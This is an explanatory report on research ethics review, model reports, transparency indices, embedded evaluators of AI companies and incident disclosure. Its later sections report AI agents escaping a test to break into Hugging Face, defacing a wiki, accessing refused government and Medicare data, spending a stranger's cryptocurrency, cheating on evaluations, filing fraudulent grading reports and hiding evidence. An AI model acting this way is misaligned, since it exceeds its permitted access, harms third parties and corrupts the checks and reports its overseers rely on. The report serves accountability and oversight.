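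The team also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. The team invited 25 authors to be interviewed, and three agreed. One had rewritten the introduction and abstract but hardly touched the methods, and compared review to a "coin flip". Another had recruited 5,000 participants for further annotation, but thought the main criticism concerned presentation.

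The 17% figure could understate the effect of flags. The study misses authors who abandoned a project because of a flag, and it couldn't trace resubmissions for three-quarters of the rejected and withdrawn papers. It also leaves out the 641 flagged papers that ICLR accepted, whose authors may have made changes during the review. But some of the 76 changes may be unrelated to the flag, since comparing two versions doesn't show why they differ.

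Some flags were probably mistaken as well. If ICLR's flags resembled those at NeurIPS in 2021, about a third pointed to no real problem, and those authors were right to leave their research alone. Mistaken flags could explain many of the 217 unchanged papers, though probably not all. The study covers only one conference and has no figures on how often authors change their methods after technical criticism, so authors may ignore reviewers' criticism in general, not just criticism about ethics. It is still much better evidence than a count of flags, because the researchers looked at what happened once the reviewers had lost their influence.

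### Passing a flag on to the next conference

Nishi and colleagues propose that authors resubmitting a rejected paper confidentially tell the next conference about any earlier ethics flag, what kind of concern it raised, and whether they changed the research or disputed the criticism. An independent ethics reviewer would then assess the concern. The ordinary reviewers wouldn't see the earlier reviews or scores, or learn which conference had rejected the paper.

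For example, a reviewer at ICLR might ask whether the voice-cloning group's speakers had agreed to let clinics use a model trained on their recordings. If ICLR rejected the paper, the group could send it to NeurIPS unchanged. The new reviewers would probably not raise the same point, judging by the 2021 experiment. NeurIPS also tells reviewers not to look for earlier reviews, because those reviews might reveal who wrote the paper. Under the proposal, the group would have to produce the consent forms or explain why the ICLR reviewer was wrong.

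But if so many flags are mistaken, some authors would have to answer the same baseless complaint at every conference. It would be fairer to pass on only the flags that an ethics reviewer had confirmed. Enforcement would also be difficult. Anyone can look up a rejected ICLR paper, but NeurIPS publishes rejected papers only if the authors agree, so conferences would have to share confidential records. There is some precedent for this, since NeurIPS already reserves the right to tell related conferences who has broken its Code.

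Nishi and colleagues also want conferences to review ethics before authors submit a full paper. This would resemble Stanford's review of grant proposals but cover researchers who had never applied for a grant.

### What belongs in a model report

Companies usually describe a new model's tests, risks and safeguards in a model report, which they can publish without going through peer review. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives outsiders a list of what to look for in the parts on chemical and biological dangers. It has 28 criteria in six groups, which cover:

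- the danger that a test concerns, and which results would confirm it or rule it out
- the questions and how the testers marked the answers
- the model version, any active safeguards, and how testers got the model to do its best
- the scores and how uncertain they are
- how well human experts or another suitable comparison did
- the company's conclusion, what would prove it wrong, and how long staff had to interpret the results before release

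If a detail could help someone build a weapon, the company can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and print that body's statement in the report. STREAM applies only to benchmarks so far, and only to how well a company reports them, so a company could meet every criterion and still have used a poor test.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM criteria to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, which came out after the reports. Of the 23 criteria compared, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report and seven were met by none. No company gave a sample question, fully explained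 how it drew out the model's abilities, or named a specific result that would have overturned its conclusion. Even for its best-reported test, Google DeepMind fully or partly met at most five of the 19 applicable criteria.

Missing details can change what a result means. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, so readers could conclude that the newer model was no more capable. OpenAI had asked the models for one correct answer per question. When SecureBio, which designed the test, asked for every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. SecureBio recommended this harder version only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI hadn't broken any rule. But its readers needed a warning that the easier version might hide an improvement.

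Companies may not want to publish as much as STREAM recommends. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, has proposed its own tiers in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. The public would get the main findings, results on public benchmarks and a study's limitations, while full threat models and in-depth evaluation methods would go only to trusted networks. Most readers would then be unable to judge the tests for themselves.

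### How much companies disclose overall

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose about their main models, including training data, safety tests and effects on society. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gave 13 companies an average score of 41. The average was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024.

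| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), IBM scored 95 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the highest score in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models and what effects the models have. No company adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used, so readers can't tell how much of a high test score is due to the model having already seen the questions.

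The drop since 2024 exaggerates the change in companies' behaviour, because Wan and colleagues revised the questions and made several harder to satisfy. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, and Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit their own reports, down from 74% a year earlier. Companies that submitted reports tended to score higher, so the Index partly measures how much effort a company puts into answering.

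A company that publishes a model's weights won't necessarily explain how it made the model. Among companies that release open weights, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. A high score also doesn't mean that a model is safe, because a company could get a point for clearly disclosing an alarming risk.

### Whether checklists are worth keeping

Barnett and colleagues complain that the NeurIPS checklist is long and tedious, doesn't reach readers, and leads researchers to treat ethics as bureaucracy. They would prefer a compulsory extra page, with good examples to follow. NeurIPS publishes the answers, but after the references and any appendices, where few people are likely to look. The ethics reviewers of 2021 found the checklist's pointers inadequate and often had to read the whole paper. The empty statement about voice cloning would also earn a "yes",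 so the checklist can't show whether authors have thought about fraud or only mentioned it.

An extra page wouldn't necessarily solve this. ISMIR authors had one and mostly didn't use it, and NIME authors, who had to write a statement, mostly repeated the headings. The 153 rhetorical changes in the ICLR study suggest that many researchers respond to an ethical question by adding text, however it is asked.

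Checklists work better for facts. An author who has to state what participants earned, or whether a board approved the study, must disclose the information, explain its absence or lie. Critics can expose a published lie, and conferences can punish it. The Transparency Index provides some evidence that direct questions bring out information. In 2024, when companies were first asked to submit reports, they disclosed something new on an average of 16.6 of the Index's 100 indicators. They knew their scores would be published, which probably helped.

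None of these studies compares the same conference with and without a checklist, so they can't show whether checklists make research safer. But answering 16 questions takes little time compared with a year's research, and dropping them would lose the factual answers along with the empty ones. Conferences could keep the factual questions and replace the one on societal impact with something harder to answer in general terms, such as "What did you change because of possible harm, and what would make you change it again?" A group that had changed nothing would have to admit it or make something up. The voice-cloning group could cite its 30-minute requirement and its limits on added fraud.

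## Giving outsiders the means to check

Readers of the voice-cloning paper have to trust the four researchers that they set their fraud limit before the tests, that every speaker agreed to the training, and that the clinics' accounts have daily limits. An outsider could settle all three points with a dated email, the consent forms and an account on the service. Companies ask the public to trust them on much more, and they have stronger reasons to withhold the evidence.

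### What each kind of access shows

| What outsiders get | What they can check | What they still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Published files, such as a paper, code and test data | Whether the results follow from the data, and whether they repeat | What the developer left out |
| Queries to the model | How it behaves, including when someone tries to misuse it | Why it behaves that way, and whether everyone gets the same version |
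| The model's internals and training data | What it learned from, and how it changed during training | How the developer uses and guards it |
| Internal documents and staff | Whether the reasons given in public match those given inside | Whatever nobody wrote down or mentioned |
| Live systems, with access like an employee's | Whether safeguards work as the developer describes | Anything outside the agreed scope |

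Testers who can only query a model depend on which version the developer offers. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided the final model, a version without guardrails, and the model's raw reasoning. A customer testing only the ordinary version might have mistaken a refusal for a lack of ability.

Even a professional evaluator may do little testing of its own. To evaluate Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. An evaluator in that position can notice contradictions in the company's figures but would struggle to notice if any were missing.

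Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deceptive behaviour, wants outsiders to examine the training process as well. They would look at versions saved during training, the tasks and rewards that shaped the model, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo worries that a scheming model, one that hides its real aims, could behave well in its final tests.

Documents and interviews let an outsider test a company's argument. For a 2025 pilot review, Anthropic gave METR existing internal material, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied heavily on evidence that the public could not see, including a survey of its staff about their use of AI. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how Anthropic had framed the questions. But METR did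 not review whether Anthropic was right to leave the underlying evidence out of the report.

### What a university group can offer cheaply

The voice-cloning group already has a hosted model and a folder of records, so it can open much of its work to checks for a few days' effort. It could make four offers:

- Five outside testers get free accounts on a version of the model that the group promises not to change for three months, so that they can compare results.
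- The testers also get written permission to attack the safeguards, for example by trying to make a voice from less than 30 minutes of speech. The group promises not to close their accounts or complain to their employers if they report what they find to the group first.
- The colleague who received the fraud limits on 3 May confirms the date and the figures in a signed note.
- A visitor spends a day with the records, picks 20 recordings at random and asks for the consent form behind each one.

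If one recording in ten lacks a valid form, the visitor's sample of 20 has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of including at least one of them. If only one in 100 lacks a form, the chance drops to 18%. So a one-day visit would probably reveal careless record-keeping but could easily miss a single patient who never agreed.

Consent forms are private, so the group should tell speakers from the start that an outsider may inspect the forms, and ask the ethics board to approve the arrangement. The outsider can read the forms on the group's computer without taking copies. The outsider should then write a paragraph on what they checked and found, and the group should print it unchanged in the paper's appendix.

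Independent researchers can arrange something similar by checking one another's work, although people who exchange favours may judge each other leniently.

### Settling the terms of an embedded assessment

Visiting a company that runs thousands of AI agents takes more preparation. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) describe this as the first embedded assessment of a leading developer's internal systems. Most of them work at GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy. They identify seven questions for the evaluators and the company to settle beforehand: what the evaluators may examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, what terms protect each side, what the evaluators publish, and whom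 they alert if they find a serious problem.

More than 100 researchers, evaluators and others have signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from September that sets out five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent of the company and control what they write.
2. The company hosts several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and lets them disclose where they disagree.
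3. Evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms.
4. The company cannot retaliate against them for unflattering conclusions.
5. They have the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

The signatories cite the Forum's AEF-1 standard as one way to put such conditions into practice, and point to its early adoption by METR, SecureBio and Transluce, an AI evaluation nonprofit. People from all three also signed the letter, so evaluators are partly setting conditions for their own work. That doesn't make the conditions wrong, but they are more demanding of companies than of evaluators. For example, they don't require evaluators to keep a company's secrets secure.

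#### Scope and information

Charnock and colleagues recommend that the first assessments cover how a company monitors its AI agents, what it prevents them from doing, and whether its models behave as it intended. They would leave out most misuse by customers but want later assessments to cover more.

Evaluators need access to systems, staff and documents because each can expose gaps in the others. An engineer may mention a step missing from the written policy, and evaluators can then check the logs to see whether anyone took it. Charnock and colleagues want companies to explain why when they refuse a request for information.

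Evaluators could instead start from a developer's claims. Apollo Research proposes that outside organisations either assess training runs themselves or verify the developer's claims about safety. Verification only works if the claims are specific. A tester could spend an afternoon trying to refute "nobody can make a voice on our service from less than 30 minutes of speech", but would have no way to test "we take misuse seriously". Checking claims takes fewer resources than an open-ended investigation and is easier to finish. But if the developer chooses the claims, evaluators may miss dangers it hasn't thought of.

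#### Duration and timing

A visit of fixed length is easy to plan but can end before the evaluators understand what they have found. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 investigating an incident. They spent six because OpenAI agreed to further visits when questions remained.

A developer that decides when evaluators visit may choose a time when it expects good results. Unannounced visits would prevent this, but they are hard to combine with background checks and supervised access. Charnock and colleagues prefer a permanent presence, as some other industries have. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at every power plant, and American bank supervisors keep examiners at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Permanent evaluators know the systems and can see whether the company fixes a problem.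 But they may also become friendly with the people they assess, so Charnock and colleagues suggest that fellow evaluators who work elsewhere review their findings.

#### Independence and payment

The Forum's conditions rule out payment that depends on the findings but would allow a flat fee. METR accepts no payment for this work, though it does take free access and tokens, the units in which companies measure and charge for use of their models. Donations fund METR, which says it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It could therefore keep operating if it lost a company's goodwill, but it would no longer be able to see that company's work.

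The prospect of a job can influence an evaluator as much as a fee can. Certain senior bank examiners in the United States must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. A similar rule for AI evaluators would be harder to apply, because few people have the necessary skills and many of them have worked for AI companies. Charnock and colleagues therefore put more weight on disclosing and managing conflicts of interest. Apollo Research bars employees from evaluating any organisation in which they have a financial interest.

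#### Publication, redaction and escalation

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer would see it first and could remove sensitive information, but not findings that are merely embarrassing. The evaluator would tell readers whether the removed material matters to the conclusions. The Forum would allow redactions only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety, and would limit how long the process can take. Intellectual property is a very broad exception in an industry where a training method can be worth billions of dollars.

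Charnock and colleagues also mention exit clauses, which could let a developer withdraw before the evaluator publishes. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would also let the company suppress the worst findings, so readers would see only the assessments that went well.

Evaluators who find something serious would first report it to a senior employee responsible for safety, who must answer for the company's response. Unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, and perhaps eventually to a government agency. The Forum wants evaluators to be able to contact the board promptly, without managers filtering what they say.

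Both sides also need legal protection. Evaluators want assurance that the company won't sue them for tests within the agreed scope. Companies worry that an outsider's notes could end up in court, as happened when a US judge ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of how quickly Anthropic is improving its models is the most revealing so far. METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They examined data on training, computing power, staffing and the performance of unreleased models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that they did not have unrestricted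 access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The published evidence comes mainly from an index that combines many benchmark scores:

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period | Months of earlier progress made in a year |
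|---|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | 23 |
| Lowest result from other reasonable choices | 1.1 | 13 |
| Highest result from other reasonable choices | 2.9 | 35 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 17 |

METR gave two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

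A reader who has only these figures could reasonably believe that Anthropic had sped up a little or almost tripled its pace. METR had more evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

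Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that it saw a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. (RSI, recursive self-improvement, is AI building better AI.) That may be true, but the redacted evidence might not settle the matter, because METR also warned that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it.

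The public still learned things from this access that it could not have learned otherwise. Mowshowitz notes that public models alone could support the view that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old pace. Data on unreleased models made that view much harder to hold.

METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. In an unpublished version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it suspected was too high, but conceded that the true figure might be above two. The public wording was accurate but left out how close the estimate was to two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

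Anthropic uses an early-warning threshold for research that AI has accelerated. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

### Who controls the final text

Evaluators' rights to publish improved considerably during 2026. The table shows the terms of five arrangements.

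| Arrangement | Access | The company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and METR, June | The model, with and without guardrails, and written answers | Had to approve the text, and could legally block some conclusions |
| Anthropic and METR, September | Ten business days of queries, among other evidence | Could review and edit a summary, which METR then signed off |
| Anthropic and METR, August to October | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Could remove any non-public information |
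| Anthropic and METR, announced in October | Six evaluators with access like an employee's | Can require narrow redactions, but has no veto |
| OpenAI and four assessors, announced in November | An agreed scope for each assessor | Can remove confidential information and request a delay |

In June OpenAI could have stopped METR from sharing any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and reported changing no conclusions because of this review. It still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". In September Anthropic could edit METR's draft summary of its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). METR approved the final wording, but readers can't see what changed.

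Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares METR's six embedded staff to bank examiners. The METR staff can use much the same tools and information as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but its other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI described its arrangements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. This fits the Forum's call for several organisations better than Anthropic's approach does, though Anthropic has announced unusually broad access for one organisation. OpenAI's four assessors publish independently, but what they can publish depends heavily on what OpenAI considers confidential. OpenAI can request a delay but not require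 one, though an assessor that hopes to be invited back may not want to refuse.

The November assessment at Anthropic shows why the wording matters. A right to remove "any non-public information" covers nearly all the evidence an embedded evaluator collects, because almost everything inside a company is non-public. If Anthropic strictly keeps its newer promise to redact narrowly, METR's next report should contain much more of the evidence.

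### The case for publishing the evidence

Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. She writes about the risk of humans losing control of AI, which researchers have no settled way to measure. She thinks it is too early to talk of "auditing" safety, because companies' claims are too vague to confirm or disprove. In her view, outsiders would do more good by investigating open questions and showing their results, as scientists do.

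Cotra expects three benefits. Companies could copy one another's safety methods, which they find legally and socially difficult to share in private. Scientists outside the industry, who would gain less than company employees from moving fast, could help write safety standards. The public could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

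METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a verdict can depend on judgement. METR tried to estimate the length of software tasks the model could complete half the time, measured by how long they take a person. But the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, and 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, if it left them out. METR published all three estimates and treated none as reliable. Readers given only "11 hours", or only "no cause for concern", would not have known that the result depended on how METR counted the cheating.

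Giving evaluators access to evidence can't replace publishing it, because an evaluator who has seen all the evidence may still misread it. Shared standards are also hard to build on a conclusion nobody else can examine. If METR had reported only that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast, another company could not have applied the same test to itself.

### The case for keeping secrets

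Anthropic says some information about its safety work could help malicious people, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its training and computing power. The November assessment had a further reason for secrecy, because publishing an explanation of how a company doubled its pace could help every competitor do the same. For anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast, that would make the problem worse.

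Evaluators can also leak secrets by accident. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Having evaluators work on company laptops in company offices reduces this risk, which is one of the main arguments for embedding them instead of sending them files.

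More than one outside body could still review confidential evidence. A company could let two evaluation organisations see the same material and publish whether they reached the same conclusion. A government body could also read the unredacted report. Mowshowitz, who accepts the redactions as necessary to get a report at all, wants Congress to see the full version and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. Neither option would let outside scientists build on the evidence, but the public would no longer depend on a single organisation's judgement.

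### How far evaluators depend on goodwill

No law required Anthropic to let METR work inside the company. According to Novelli and colleagues, accountability requires, among other things, a forum that can interrogate the actor and whose authority the actor recognises. A company that invites an evaluator meets these conditions only while it honours the invitation. It also risks the evaluator publishing embarrassing findings, which competitors can avoid by refusing all visits. Charnock and colleagues fear that this could discourage companies from taking part.

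So far, METR has criticized Anthropic without losing its access. In May it publicly found that Anthropic had not adequately supported a conclusion about risk, and by August it was examining Anthropic's internal data. This is encouraging, but 2026 was an unusual year. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public during the assessment (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), and its chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down. A company with less to gain from scrutiny, or with a worse result to hide, might respond to criticism differently.

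### Researchers without an invitation

Most researchers will never work inside an AI company. They can test open-weight models without permission, as METR did with models from DeepSeek and Qwen. To test a closed model, they need an account, which the company can cancel. Terms of service commonly forbid customers from bypassing safeguards or reverse-engineering the model, and a safety test may require both.

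The film artist Reid Southen lost his Midjourney account after he showed that the company's image generator could produce near-copies of scenes from films. He and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described the case in IEEE Spectrum in 2024. Losing an account is a minor penalty, but it ends the research, and the threat of a lawsuit could stop others from starting.

Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that companies promise not to sue researchers who test models in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find, and not to suspend their accounts. Companies could let universities or other independent bodies decide who qualifies. These promises would protect researchers the company had never heard of, whereas a safe harbour in an embedded evaluator's contract protects only that evaluator.

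Companies reasonably object that a fraudster can claim to be a researcher. Good intentions are not enough either, since the Zurich team believed its Reddit experiment was worthwhile. A safe harbour therefore needs conditions, such as requiring researchers to leave other users' data alone and to report dangerous findings privately first.

Under the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their models after release, including versions with the fewest safeguards, and publish the criteria for choosing those evaluators. Companies must not retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow the company's disclosure procedure and don't deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as threats. The disclosure procedure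 normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. Because the company chooses the evaluators, researchers it rejects don't have this protection.

Researchers may also need data about how people use a system. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines. Someone studying telephone fraud could request data on how advertisements for voice-cloning tools spread on a large video site. The law doesn't give researchers a general right to see an AI company's training data or its records of misuse.

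### What companies must do and what they have only promised

No government requires companies to host embedded evaluators, and the rules on other outside checks vary widely.

| Source | What it calls for | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Independent evaluators test the most advanced models | On companies that sign |
| Illinois law SB 315 | An independent audit every year | Yes, for large developers of frontier models |
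| California law SB 53 | Regular summaries, sent to the state, of catastrophic risks from a company's internal use of AI | Yes, but it needs no outside evaluator for these summaries |
| White House accord | Outside auditors | No |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's embedded assessments | Evaluators inside the company | Only through each company's own agreements |

The EU code excuses a company from using outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is about as safe as one the company has already assessed, or safer. The second is when the company can't find qualified evaluators after an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, although it must then allow for the extra uncertainty in its risk assessment. The second exception may matter a good deal because few organisations can do this work.

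In Illinois, the auditor checks whether a company has complied with the section of the law that requires it to publish a safety framework and describe how it uses third parties. This is narrower than checking whether the company's models are safe, because a company could comply fully with an unambitious framework.

In September 2026 several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that includes working with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January, so the auditors may start work a month before they have standards to measure those controls against.

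## Reporting failures, speaking up and facing consequences

Suppose that four months after the voice-cloning service opens to clinics, a bank calls the researchers to report that someone who sounded exactly like one of their patients has moved $40,000 out of her account. The researchers check their logs and find that a thief used a clinic's password to download the voice files of 14 patients.

### The first days

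The group has to stop the harm without destroying the evidence. If the engineer deletes the clinic's account, she may also delete the record of which files the thief took. She should suspend the account and copy the logs before she repairs anything.

| Step | Who owes it | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Contain the harm | Whoever runs the system | At once |
| Preserve records | The developer, and any clinic or host with logs | Before anyone repairs or deletes anything |
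| Tell the people affected | The organisation responsible for their data | In the EU, without undue delay if the risk to them is high; under US health-privacy rules, within 60 days |
| Tell the authorities | The same organisation, and the lead researcher for an ethics board | In the EU, normally within 72 hours for a breach of personal data; US guidance suggests one or two weeks for an ethics board |
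| Publish an account | The developer | Seldom a legal deadline |
| Correct or retract the paper | The authors, then the journal or conference | Once they know which claims are wrong |

The 72 hours start when the organisation learns of the breach, and it will rarely understand everything by then, so EU law lets it report in stages. The group can do the same with its patients:

> On Tuesday we learned that someone had used a clinic's password to download 14 voice files, including yours. With your file, they can make any sentence sound as if you said it, and they have used another patient's file to steal from her bank. Please ask your bank and your family not to rely on your voice alone over the phone. We have suspended the clinic's account and given our logs to the police. We don't yet know who took the files. We will write again within two weeks.

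When an AI agent causes the failure, investigators also need to reconstruct what it did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep information such as activity logs and details of the tools the agent could use. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect their logging tools as carefully as any other critical security system.

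### Corrections and retractions

The group estimated in its paper that stolen accounts and devices would lead to ten extra fraud attempts a year. A criminal has now obtained 14 voices in one theft, so the group should publish a dated correction to that estimate. It needn't retract the paper, because the method still works as described. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, recommends a correction when a small part of an otherwise reliable paper is wrong, and a retraction when the findings are unreliable or the research was unethical. If the group had forged its consent forms, for example, a journal could retract the paper even if every measurement in it was right. An editor who can't yet tell whether a paper should be corrected or retracted can publish an "expression of concern" to warn readers.

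A university can also disown a paper. In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) announced that it had no confidence in the data behind a widely discussed paper on AI and scientists' productivity, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. The author, a doctoral student, had left the university. MIT cited student privacy and didn't explain what was wrong, so other economists knew they shouldn't rely on the paper but didn't learn how the problem had arisen.

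Datasets and models are harder to withdraw than papers. In December 2023 researchers at Stanford found links to suspected images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset for training image generators. Its creators took it offline and released a cleaned version the following August, but they couldn't recall the copies that people already had.

### OpenAI's published cases

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to a benchmark. They took about 17,600 actions in two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI took at least a week from the first misbehaviour to discover that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Hugging Face needed to know as urgently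 as it would have if someone had misused the models.

In September Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German-language wiki about coding. The agents reportedly made more than 15,000 edits there (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). OpenAI said it chose not to disclose the incident because it resembled others it had already shared. Fortune (2026) reported that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about the incident for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but that denial doesn't address whether executives did.

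OpenAI then published a procedure for disclosing such cases, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports. Fried and Sabin (2026) explain in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that any employee can flag a case for the safety and alignment teams to review. If the case is ready for disclosure, OpenAI promises to report it publicly within six business days, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations, which generally involve third parties, take longer. Employees who disagree with a decision not to disclose can appeal to senior leadership.

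The cases that affect outsiders are therefore likely to appear last, although OpenAI may publish an initial notice while it investigates. If the employees' account is right, appealing to senior leadership also wouldn't have helped much with the wiki, because executives were the ones who wanted silence.

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most had happened in May or June and that OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. In one case that OpenAI rated critical, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had at first refused it access. Its written reasoning repeatedly questioned whether this was ethical, but it continued. During a test on 26 June, another model paid for something with a stranger's cryptocurrency, and OpenAI discovered this in September. In October,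 a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings.

These reports are useful because they include embarrassing details and the company's response. OpenAI said it had blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring. But it did not name the government website, and outsiders can't tell how many cases it withheld. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) notes that the framework is voluntary, so the company can still conceal incidents.

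The number of published cases is also a poor measure of how a company's agents behave. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public sources, of which 21 came from Anthropic's recent model reports and three from an OpenAI blog post. A company that published nothing would have contributed none, however its agents behaved.

### The Medicare breach

One of OpenAI's agents broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending. The government later released almost 100 pages of messages about the incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to reconstruct who knew what, and when:

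| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a security flaw | 88 |
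| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learn of it | 92 |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident, in a review that covered "billions" of agent runs. That delay is partly excusable, since a company can't report what it hasn't noticed, though better monitoring would have shortened it. The next 29 days are much harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew about the breach but hadn't told the Australians. It then reported the breach to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, where nobody saw the message for almost 36 hours.

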